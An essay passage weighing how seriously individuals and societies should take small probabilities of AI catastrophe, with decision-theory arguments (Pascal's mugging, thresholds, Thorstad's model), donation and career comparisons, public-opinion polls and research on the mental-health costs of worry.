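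### Pascal's mugging

If a one-in-a-million chance can justify a career because 8 billion lives are at stake, perhaps a far smaller chance could justify almost anything. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a little money. Pascal is nearly sure the stranger is lying. But if he thinks the promise has even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, paying buys him 1,000 happy days in expectation. If he thinks it less likely, the stranger can promise more.

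Pascal can't easily escape by setting the probability at exactly zero, because under the standard rule for updating on evidence, a probability of zero never changes. He would have to keep believing the offer was impossible even after the stranger had taken him to the Seventh Dimension several times.

In another version, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says that the brewery behind one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. The stranger adds that someone who reasons like Pascal will have to spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to cause extinction.

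Pascal's mugging involves a probability so small that only enormous stakes make it worth considering. A 5% chance of AI catastrophe is too large to fit that description. Most people would take a one-in-20 chance of their own death seriously, even if the other 8 billion people were safe.

One person's effect on the 5% risk may be such a case. The one-in-a-million career looks worthwhile only because so many lives are at stake. On Kosonen's cautious figures, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion. Still, the number of people alive, unlike the stranger's promise, can't be raised to win an argument. With 8 billion lives at stake, the $10,000 would save an expected 0.8 of a life, less than it would if spent on bed nets.

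The evidence also differs. Pascal has no more reason to think that paying will bring happy days than that it will bring an equally vast disaster, so the two possibilities may cancel out. An AI safety researcher can at least look for reasons to think a project is more likely to help than to harm. Without such reasons, the researcher is in much the same position as Pascal.

### Ignoring small probabilities

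Some thinkers would stop the mugger by treating any probability below a threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and he thought reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a coin landing tails 50 times in a row, and says that reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

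All three running cases are far above these thresholds. A personal effect of one in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but two billion times Monton's. Someone deciding on a career would have to choose between them, and the reasons given for them don't help much. The man in Buffon's example ignores a small risk each day, but over a year those risks add up to about 3.6%, which he would be foolish to ignore.

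Whether a chance falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen points out that a pandemic has only a tiny chance of ending humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. The same is true of every other hour, so someone could ignore them all one by one. If we divide a 5% p(doom) evenly over the days in 20 years, each day's chance is about 1 in 146,000, just below Condorcet's threshold. At 30% it is about 1 in 24,000, which is below only Buffon's threshold. At 90% it is about 1 in 8,100, above both thresholds, but dividing the days into hours puts all three cases below both. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the same objection to ignoring unlikely possibilities.

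A simple threshold also makes a free lottery ticket worthless if the chance of winning is small enough, even though the ticket can't make anyone worse off. Kosonen considers using tiny probabilities only to break ties, but finds that this fails in more complicated cases. Another proposal is to ignore the very best and very worst outcomes if they are improbable enough. This handles both the ticket and the divided hours, but a person who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads back to verdicts as extreme as paying the mugger or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

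Rejecting thresholds altogether also leads to a problem. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, but you could multiply that number by ten by accepting a 1% lower chance of success. That seems a good trade. Now suppose you keep getting the same offer. After about 1,375 trades, you have given up 1,000 certain rescues for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. If that is a mistake, you should have refused one of the trades, but each looked as good as the one before. Kosonen calls this the continuum argument.

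People already act on one-in-a-million risks in ordinary life, but those risks can add up through repetition, while a career is closer to a single attempt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who put the chance of dying at about one in a million for every 35 miles on a bicycle or 500 miles in a car. Nobody thinks a cyclist is a fanatic for wearing a helmet, but someone who cycles 35 miles a week for 40 years runs that risk about 2,080 times, which makes their lifetime risk about 0.2%.

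In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but argued that we can't when our act may affect a very large number of people, or when people will take the same chance a very large number of times, because the large number roughly makes up for the small chance. He imagined engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a part of a nuclear reactor will fail disastrously on a given day. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 such parts, we should expect a disaster about every ten days.

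AI safety work meets Parfit's first condition, because doom would affect everyone. If many people face the same choice of career, it meets the second as well. Parfit's argument shows that the small size of a chance is a poor reason to disregard it, though it doesn't show that any particular career has a one-in-a-million effect.

Kosonen gives a similar argument about an asteroid heading for the Earth. Suppose there are 100,000 launch sites, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Humanity has a better than 99% chance of surviving if they all fire, but none will fire if every crew ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. She thinks that to avoid this, people who use a threshold would have to apply it to the chance that everyone succeeds together, and together people probably can affect the risk of extinction.

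A reader of the *Summary* objected that he can't choose what other people do, so he saw no reason to count the effects of their choices. That is a fair objection to applying the threshold to the collective probability, but the launch crews need that probability only if they have already adopted a threshold. Without one, the 400,000 lives a single launch saves in expectation are reason enough to fire. The collective effect can also be too small to pass a threshold. On Kosonen's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work changes the risk by 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore. If the risk were 5% and the money still removed a hundredth of it, the change would be 1 in 2,000, which is large enough for Buffon to count.

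### If the danger never ends

Many people who work on catastrophic risk also count the people who could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. By this count, a donor's one-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth a million lives, which makes the similarity to Pascal's mugging much stronger.

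Thorstad thinks such calculations leave out the other dangers humanity would still have to survive. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, its risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. People who worry about extinction often put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is high, and argues that this makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable. In his simplest model, every century is worth the same and carries the same risk r of extinction from any cause. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is

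(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, humanity's future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

The same formula works for 20-year periods. If each period carries a 5% risk of extinction and humanity survives the first one, it can expect to last about 400 years in all, counting those 20. At 30% it can expect 67 years, and at 90% only 22. Removing a hundredth of the risk in the first period lowers the probability of extinction 18 times as much at 90% as at 5%, but the future it protects is only an eighteenth as long, so the two effects cancel out exactly.

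| Risk in the next 20 years | Gain from removing 1% of it, if every later period is as dangerous | Gain if the danger then ends and humanity lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 years | 50 years |
| 30% | 0.2 years | 300 years |
| 90% | 0.2 years | 900 years |

The main reply to Thorstad, shown in the last column, is that humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad agrees that this could make prevention extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous time is short. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should do a great deal to lower that risk. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

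In his example, the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils and 0.1% a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries if that period lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts 20.

Thorstad doubts the danger will end soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Some hope humanity will become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that the largest countries already contain over 15% of the world's people, and many others at least 5%, so a united humanity would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as each of these countries does. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety, as they do on the environment. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, and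 Thorstad thinks technology is more likely to be.

He deliberately leaves aside the reason that matters most for AI doom. If people build a superintelligence that does what they intend, it might help them control the other dangers, so the risk could fall sharply within a few decades. It might also create new dangers. Nobody knows, but the reply holds even without confidence either way. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the last column of the table still gets an expected gain of about 5 years at 5%, 30 years at 30% and 90 years at 90%, far more than 0.2. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

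Thorstad's argument has less effect on the value of saving the 8,000 lives, because those people are already alive and have decades left at most. If someone with 50 years left is saved from catastrophe today but the risk continues at the same rate, they can still expect to live 47 of those years at a 5% risk and 33 at 30%. At 90% they can expect only nine, so saving them is worth less than a fifth of what it would be if the risk ended today.

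### What a specialist, a donor and everyone else can do

A specialist, such as a machine learning researcher who could work on controlling AI systems, has the strongest reason to make reducing AI risk their career. They should count only what they would add beyond whoever would otherwise get the job. If that difference, after allowing for possible harm, lowers p(doom) by more than one in 50 million, they will save more people than the donor who gives $20,000 a year to bed nets. They should spend some time checking whether their work raises or lowers the risk, and be ready to leave an employer that uses it mainly to develop AI faster.

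Even so, a full-time job takes less than a third of a person's waking hours, and the calculation doesn't show that anyone is obliged to take it. By the same reasoning, people would have to give most of their income to bed nets, because $5,000 spent on nets saves a stranger's life more reliably than any career in AI safety. Someone who thinks morality allows them to keep most of their income can consistently think it allows them to choose their own work. They should still admit that working on AI safety may be their best chance to help, however small that chance is.

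Donors can use Kosonen's method with their own p(doom). She estimated that $10,000 spent on bed nets saves 2.5 lives. The table shows how many people alive today the same money would save if spent on AI safety.

| p(doom) | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 240 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 720 | 7.2 |

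In the first column, AI safety is much better in all three cases. In the second, bed nets are better at 5%, the two are almost equal at 30%, and AI safety is better only at 90%. A donor would therefore learn more by finding out what a particular organisation has achieved than by trying to decide between 5% and 30%. Donors who want good evidence that their money works can reasonably choose bed nets.

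Someone with no relevant skill has little reason to reorganise their working life around AI. If they took a safety job from a better candidate, they would make things worse. *Another Way to Be Okay*, by a writer who helps people with relationship and sexual problems, tells readers that they may work on something unrelated to the world's largest dangers and that this work still counts. People outside AI safety can also do a great deal of good by donating. A nurse who gives $2,000 a year to bed nets for 40 years saves about 16 people, in addition to those she helps at work, and she doesn't need an opinion about the chance of AI catastrophe to do so.

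## Why a society must attend to what many of its members can set aside

A nurse can leave AI risk to people better placed to reduce it. If everyone did the same, nobody would recruit, fund and oversee those people. Barak holds that societies should worry about doom and that individuals mostly shouldn't. Both rules can be right only if a society has some way to turn its concern into work that particular people do.

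### A million people who each reason correctly

Preventing doom is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits if humanity survives, including people who did nothing to help, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Flood defences are another example. People who decide separately whether to contribute to a public good tend to provide too little of it, because each bears the full burden of their own contribution and receives only a tiny part of the benefit.

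Suppose a million people could each give 100 hours to reducing AI risk. If all of them did, they would cut the risk by a fifth, with each person contributing equally. Each has 50 years left to live and would lose all 50 in an AI catastrophe.

| p(doom) | Fall in p(doom) if all million contribute | Expected life each person gains from their own 100 hours | Expected life each person gains if all million contribute |
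|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 16 seconds | 6 months |
| 30% | 6 percentage points | 95 seconds | 3 years |
| 90% | 18 percentage points | under 5 minutes | 9 years |

At 5%, a person who gives 100 hours gains 16 seconds of expected life, whether or not the other 999,999 people contribute. Someone who considers only their own survival should therefore keep the hours. But if all million people do this, each loses six months of expected life to save 100 hours, even though none of them is mistaken about their own effect.

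If an hour given up counts the same as an hour of life gained, the million should act together whenever p(doom) is above about 0.1%. A person acting alone for their own sake shouldn't do so even at 100%, because the 100 hours would gain them only about five minutes of life. These results are close to Barak's two thresholds, but they depend on how much of the risk people can remove. If the million together could remove only one part in 10,000, the effort wouldn't be worthwhile at any probability. So a society has a reason to act only if the probability is above zero and it can do something useful about the risk.

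People who count strangers' lives can justify spending time on the risk. If the chance of doom is 5% and doom means extinction, one person who spends 100 hours on it prevents 80 deaths in expectation, which is an excellent use of the time. People neglect the risk when they care mostly about themselves and their families, or when they round a chance of one in 100 million down to zero.

### Whether the advice is a call to quietism

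The commenter on *You will be OK* who accused Barak of quietism argued that in a democracy "we all control the decisions" that determine whether we will be OK. On this view, telling people to focus on other things conflicts with their duty as citizens. But Barak was writing about what one person controls, and the commenter about what all citizens control together. In the example, 16 seconds and six months are correct answers to different questions.

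Another commenter made the complaint through a parody in which civilians on a space station are frightened of the powerful crystal minds in a nebula ahead. A crew member hugs them and says they will be OK, while that crew member's division lobbies the captains to fly further in. Barak replied that people who work on alignment are trying to steer the ship safely. He added that he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of campaigning for AI regulation or a pause, and that people should exercise their right to argue for what they believe. Similarly, he wrote that ordinary Americans and Russians probably should have done more for nuclear disarmament during the Cold War.

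This means Barak isn't recommending quietism, but people who follow his advice could still drift into it. He compared sensible precautions to wearing a seatbelt. Drivers see their seatbelts on every trip, but nothing in daily life reminds citizens to ask what their representatives think about AI. Someone who puts the subject out of mind may need to decide in advance when to come back to it, for instance before each election.

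Voting takes little time and can do a lot of good. Suppose a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and one candidate's policy would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth. A vote for that candidate prevents 8 deaths in expectation if p(doom) is 5%, 48 if it is 30% and 144 if it is 90%. Even if the policy would do only a hundredth as much good, an hour spent finding the right candidate and voting prevents 0.08 deaths in expectation at 5%, close to the 0.11 for an hour of the one-in-a-million career.

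The calculation assumes that such a candidate exists. One of Mahajan's readers complained that ordinary Americans have no way even to register that they want their government to be sensible about AI. By September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, politicians from Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon on the right were calling for federal action. But these calls had achieved little, and President Trump favoured fast development.

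### Leaving most of the work to a few

A society could employ about 2,800 people full time for 20 years to work the same 100 million hours as a million part-time volunteers, and specialists would probably achieve more per hour. Paying these 2,800 people $100,000 a year each would cost $5.6 billion in total, or about $56 for each of 100 million taxpayers.

A self-interested person who refuses to give 100 hours alone can still sensibly vote for a law that makes everyone give 100 hours, or the equivalent in taxes, because the law gets them six months in return. Societies pay for flood defences this way, and most of the people they protect rarely think about floods.

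Governments face the same problem with one another. A country that slows down its own AI companies takes on the burden itself, while the rest of the world shares the benefit. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 American adults in mid-September. People generally wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, so diplomacy has to be part of the effort.

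Dividing the labour also fails if the specialists aren't doing their part. One of Barak's commenters thought much of young people's anxiety came from a feeling that nobody was preparing for anything, and pointed out that OpenAI had disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Most of us can cross a bridge without thinking about it because engineers built it and inspectors who don't work for the builder check it. Many Americans doubt that anyone is doing this for AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. People who leave the technical work to others can still insist on independent inspections, which takes far less time than learning to carry them out.

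### Choosing as if for everyone

People who were superrational in Hofstadter's sense would cooperate without a law. He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The million people with 100 hours to give face a larger version of this dilemma. If they were all superrational, either all of them would contribute or none would, and since each is better off if everyone contributes, they all would.

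People's decisions don't have to match perfectly for the 100 hours to be worthwhile. At a p(doom) of 5%, it is enough for a person's decision to contribute to go along with the same decision by about 23,000 others. That number falls to about 3,800 at 30% and 1,300 at 90%. Equivalently, at 5%, a person's choice to contribute would have to indicate that each of the million people is 2.3 percentage points more likely to contribute.

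Even that may be too much to expect. Most of the million have never thought about the question in this form, so a superrational reader's decision is evidence mainly about other people who have. There may be 1,300 such people, but 23,000 seems doubtful. A superrational person who thinks the others aren't superrational should keep the hours too.

People can deliberately link their choices by pledging to contribute only if 25,000 others sign the same pledge. This removes the fear of giving 100 hours for nothing, but not the temptation to leave the signing to others. A law is more reliable because it works even among people who don't think alike.

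### What the public believes and what it puts first

Laws need public support, and a good deal of it seems to exist. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Twenty percent thought it very likely that AI will destroy humanity and another 34% thought it somewhat likely, or 53% in total after rounding.

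The question had no time limit, and respondents could choose what "somewhat likely" meant, so the result doesn't mean that half of Americans have a p(doom) above 50% within 20 years. In the same survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said both. Those beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, but the overlap suggests that many people were making up their minds as they answered.

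Polls that ask other questions get very different numbers. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, after Coxon left Anthropic and AI companies called for a slowdown, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the difference between 27% and 73% doesn't show that opinion moved that far in four months. A Politico poll the same month, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 17% thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. Barak's rule for individuals may not apply to that 17%, even on his own terms.

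Trends within a single poll series are easier to interpret, and they are mixed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center (2026) asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

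None of these polls asked how often people think about AI doom. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 45% had heard, read or seen "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, but most of what they encountered could have been about chatbots and jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. That comes closer to measuring attention to AI doom, though it covers one unusual month.

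A second question in The Argument's poll gives the best evidence about priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters as a whole. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because voters can still care about an issue outside their top two. But most people who expect extinction already seem to do what Barak advises individuals to do.

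This makes it easier for governments to neglect the risk. Most voters favor safety standards, but few will vote against a politician who ignores them. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make the public care more. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt the Republicans became clear only after it happened. After an AI catastrophe it would be too late to react, so the public would have to learn from smaller incidents.

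### Whether attention to doom crowds out other harms

Some critics think that AI doom already gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. This concern resembles the "finite pool of worry", an idea from research on risk perception that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they become less afraid of other dangers as they become more afraid of one.

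Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about AI directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated the possible effects of AI. If people have a fixed amount of worry, the headlines about existential risk should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms.

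The table gives the effect of those headlines compared with reading none, in points on the rating scale.

| Rating | First experiment to measure it | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
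| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who test many hypotheses will get some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the rises of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were statistically significant. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.28 is what we would see if about one reader in four moved up one step. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the critics, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. In all groups, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

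This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, at least just after they read the news. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a legislator who spends an hour on extinction can't spend the same hour on deepfakes. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

Even so, the time a society spends on AI isn't fixed. Suppose a parliament gives AI ten days a year, all of them on present harms. If alarm about catastrophe raises the total to 15 days, and catastrophe takes four of them, present harms get 11. If the total stays at ten and catastrophe still takes four, present harms get six. Nobody has shown which case is closer to what happens.

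The public is unlikely to forget the nearer harms. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to prevent catastrophe may do better by asking for measures that also address present harms. For example, independent inspectors could test the same AI system for bias and for signs that it resists human control.

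## What worry costs and what it achieves

Messages about extinction frighten some readers, whether or not they win votes. Barak thinks constant worry about doom is bad for mental health and makes people who work on AI risk worse at their jobs. Psychologists have studied the harm to mental health, though mostly in people afraid of nuclear war. The evidence for the harm to work comes mainly from what people in AI safety have noticed about themselves and their colleagues.

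### Why more thinking stops helping

Someone who is solving a problem works out what they could do, chooses, acts and checks the result. Worry stops before the choice, but people can easily mistake it for useful work because it also involves concentrating on a danger. Suppose a woman whose p(doom) is 30% has decided how to vote, how much to donate and whether to stay in her job. If she then spends an evening thinking about doom, she has nothing to decide unless an election, a job offer or important news has reopened one of those questions.

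Many everyday worries end when the outcome is known, as when a student gets an exam result, but nothing similar ends a worry about AI catastrophe. Someone who assumes a constant yearly risk and puts the chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years at 5% will still put it at 5% after a safe year, because the 20 years now start a year later.

Two hours of worry every evening adds up to 14,600 hours over 20 years, or two and a half years of waking life. If those hours are worth nothing in themselves, someone with 50 years left would have to lower p(doom) by five percentage points to get the time back in expected life. If p(doom) is 5%, that would mean removing the whole risk. The highest guess in the discussion of Mahajan's essay was that a career of research could lower it by one percentage point.

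Worriers can take some comfort from how seldom their fears come true. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), the psychologists Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of excessive, hard-to-control worry, to record their worries and then check over a month whether they came true. About 91% of the worries did not come true.

That is reassuring about missed deadlines and quarrels with friends, but it is almost no evidence about doom. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of doom in any one month is about 0.02% in the 5% case, 0.15% in the 30% case and 1% in the 90% case. Someone who wrote "AI will destroy humanity" in their worry diary would have to mark it untrue in about 99 months out of 100, even if their 90% estimate was exactly right.

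### Fear of nuclear war and mental illness

The best evidence on long-term harm comes from a Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004). It started with about 1,500 adolescents, aged just under 17 on average, who filled in a questionnaire in the two months before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Over a five-year follow-up, fear of nuclear war was associated with a higher risk of mental disorder in young adulthood.

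Their title says that fear *increases* the risk, but a study of this kind can't easily show that. Measuring the fear years before the disorder makes it less likely that the disorder caused the fear. But a teenager already prone to anxiety may be both more afraid of war and more likely to become ill later.

Suppose 200 teenagers in a group of 1,000 are anxious by temperament. Half of them fear nuclear war, and 40% later develop a disorder, whether or not they fear war. Of the other 800, 10% fear war and 10% develop a disorder, again independently of each other. Fear of war causes none of the disorders in this example, yet 27% of the teenagers who fear war develop one, compared with 14% of the rest. Researchers can adjust for how anxious people were at the start, but a questionnaire is unlikely to measure this fully.

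Only about 700 people, 47% of those who answered the Finnish questionnaire, agreed to take part in the follow-up. The study could have missed some of the illness if, for example, people who were coping badly were less willing to do so.

Surveys taken at a single moment are harder still to interpret. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, used answers from 3,091 adults in the third week of March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. By their measures, 23.1% probably had depression and 16.0% probably had an anxiety disorder. Greater fear of nuclear war was associated with 1.22 times the odds of depression, with a plausible range of 1.12 to 1.33. For a person at average risk, this corresponds to a probability of depression of about 27% instead of 23%.

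The survey can't show whether the fear or the depression came first. Fear of a conventional war had almost the same association with depression, at 1.25 times the odds. If the thought of total destruction did special harm, we might expect fear of nuclear war to have the stronger link.

*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a similar survey of Czech university students, in which those who feared nuclear war more also had higher scores for depression and anxiety. Nearly a quarter of the students had started to prepare for a nuclear accident, for instance by finding the nearest shelter or storing food. If fear made them prepare, that counts in its favour, but a student needs to find the shelter only once and doesn't have to keep worrying afterwards.

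Fear of AI doom may affect people in much the same way, but someone would have to study it to find out. Individual stories don't separate the causes. One reader of *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* described months of panic attacks after an illness and alarming news about AI came at the same time, and either alone could have caused them.

### Putting worry off until later

It would be unethical to make a random half of a group fear doom for five years, but researchers can choose people at random to receive help with worrying less and then see whether their health improves. *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective* describes a trial of this kind in which psychologists saw each patient twice, a week apart. The first session lasted 90 minutes and dealt mainly with the belief that worry is uncontrollable.

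For the next six days, the patients had to postpone any worry to a set time later in the day, and then spend no more than 30 minutes on it. When a worry came up earlier, they were to accept its presence without following it or fighting it. The exercise is also an experiment, because someone who manages to postpone a worry learns that they have some control over it.

The trial compared the patients with people on a waiting list, so any advantage for the treated patients may have come from postponing worry, talking with a psychologist or simply expecting to improve. Six days is also too short to show whether less worry prevents illness years later. *Reducing worry and rumination in young adults via a mobile phone app* describes a planned trial that measures worry after six weeks, and depression and anxiety after six and 12 weeks. It calls worry and rumination (going over bad feelings again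 and again) "potential predictors" of later illness, which leaves open whether they cause it.

Still, postponing worry is easy to try. Half an hour a day adds up to about 183 hours a year, a quarter of the time taken by two hours every evening. The choice of time may matter too. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) had slept badly for a while without knowing why. Their girlfriend suggested that the cause might be *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk that they had been reading in bed, and the trouble went away when they stopped. Another reader hoped this didn't mean people should avoid stressful subjects. It needn't, since people can read the same book earlier in the day.

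### Burnout and false emergencies

Barak's claim that worry makes people worse at their jobs is harder to test. A commenter on *You will be OK* suggested looking at climate activists who consider anything short of maximum alarm complacent. The commenter had the impression that these activists tend to dismiss real progress, lose working time to distress and fight among themselves over who is pure enough, but admitted to not knowing those groups well.

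Another commenter objected that people who think climate change will probably end humanity are wrong, and that people with poor judgement would be less effective even if they felt calm. The Finnish study has the same problem, because a third factor could explain both the fear and the harm.

Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, has seen a lot of burnout in AI safety. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) described people who wore themselves out on machine learning internships she thought unlikely to help, and others who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies. Several had told her they put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. These are one person's observations, and she said she didn't know why burnout was so common. Her essay also gives two principles for deciding when to put normal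 life on hold.

Whether it makes sense to sacrifice other things to get more done in an emergency depends on how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals, exercise and time off, or by running up debts, but all of these make things harder later. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may be right to stay up all night, while someone with a year will probably get more done by going to bed.

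Suppose a researcher goes from working 40 hours a week to 60, burns out after 26 weeks and can't work for the next 26. A colleague who stays at 40 hours catches up in week 39 and is 520 hours ahead by the end of the year. The longer hours help only if the work has to be finished before week 39. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of doom by then is 0.2% in the 5% case, 1.3% in the 30% case and about 8% in the 90% case. So even someone who expects doom within 20 years should usually work at a pace they can keep up.

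These percentages understate how soon the work might be needed, because the last chance to prevent doom could come well before doom itself. Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than 30. But her advice depends less on the dates than on her other principle, that people should sacrifice their general abilities only when they know how to solve the problem.

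She gives the example of someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. Working long hours at a dull job may leave them exhausted and slow-witted, but they know the money will save the house. She thinks nobody has such reliable knowledge about how to make AI safe. Without it, health, friendships, broad knowledge and practice at finishing projects are more likely to be useful than a few extra hours on one uncertain plan.

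Some tasks within AI safety meet both conditions. If a committee votes on an AI bill in ten days and an adviser knows exactly which question its members need answered, a week of late nights may be worthwhile. An adviser who works like that for every bill will soon become less useful.

Believing in an emergency can also lead people to make large, hasty changes. Ruby Bloom, who later wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* in 2022, after a very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky and several striking AI results had alarmed LessWrong readers. One reader got the impression that people on the forum wanted others to quit their jobs and borrow heavily for a degree in machine learning. Others replied that this was unnecessary, because grants were available and many useful jobs needed no such degree. *A Quick Guide* pointed out that even the people who expected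 powerful AI soonest were thinking in years rather than weeks, and that it was fine to have nothing to contribute yet.

The feeling of emergency can be appealing. A reader of Salamon's essay admitted to being drawn to situations in which every move is forced, because they remove the awkwardness and responsibility of choosing. Salamon thinks a scare can also do people good if it wakes them up to habits and obligations that never made sense, and they drop them. She suggests telling the two responses apart by whether people still make time for other things. A person who has woken up tends to exercise, see friends and take an interest in new things, while a person who is borrowing from the future says there is no time for any of that.

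### Accepting the outcome or accepting the fear

Commenters on *You will be OK* who wanted an alternative to Barak's advice often recommended acceptance. One who had worked with hospice patients recalled that those most at peace were usually the ones who had fully accepted that they were dying. This commenter thought that Mahajan's essay looked like healthy grief, and that telling him the experts had things in hand would probably encourage denial. Another wrote that people with terminal cancer, or villagers who know that attackers will probably kill them, can feel okay in a way that doesn't depend on a good outcome. Someone replied that villagers who readily accept the burning of their village tend to die sooner than those who resist.

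Barak objected that the chance of doom is far too low to justify comparing humanity's situation to a hospice or a doomed village. He added that AI, unlike nuclear war, will affect everyone even if the worst never happens.

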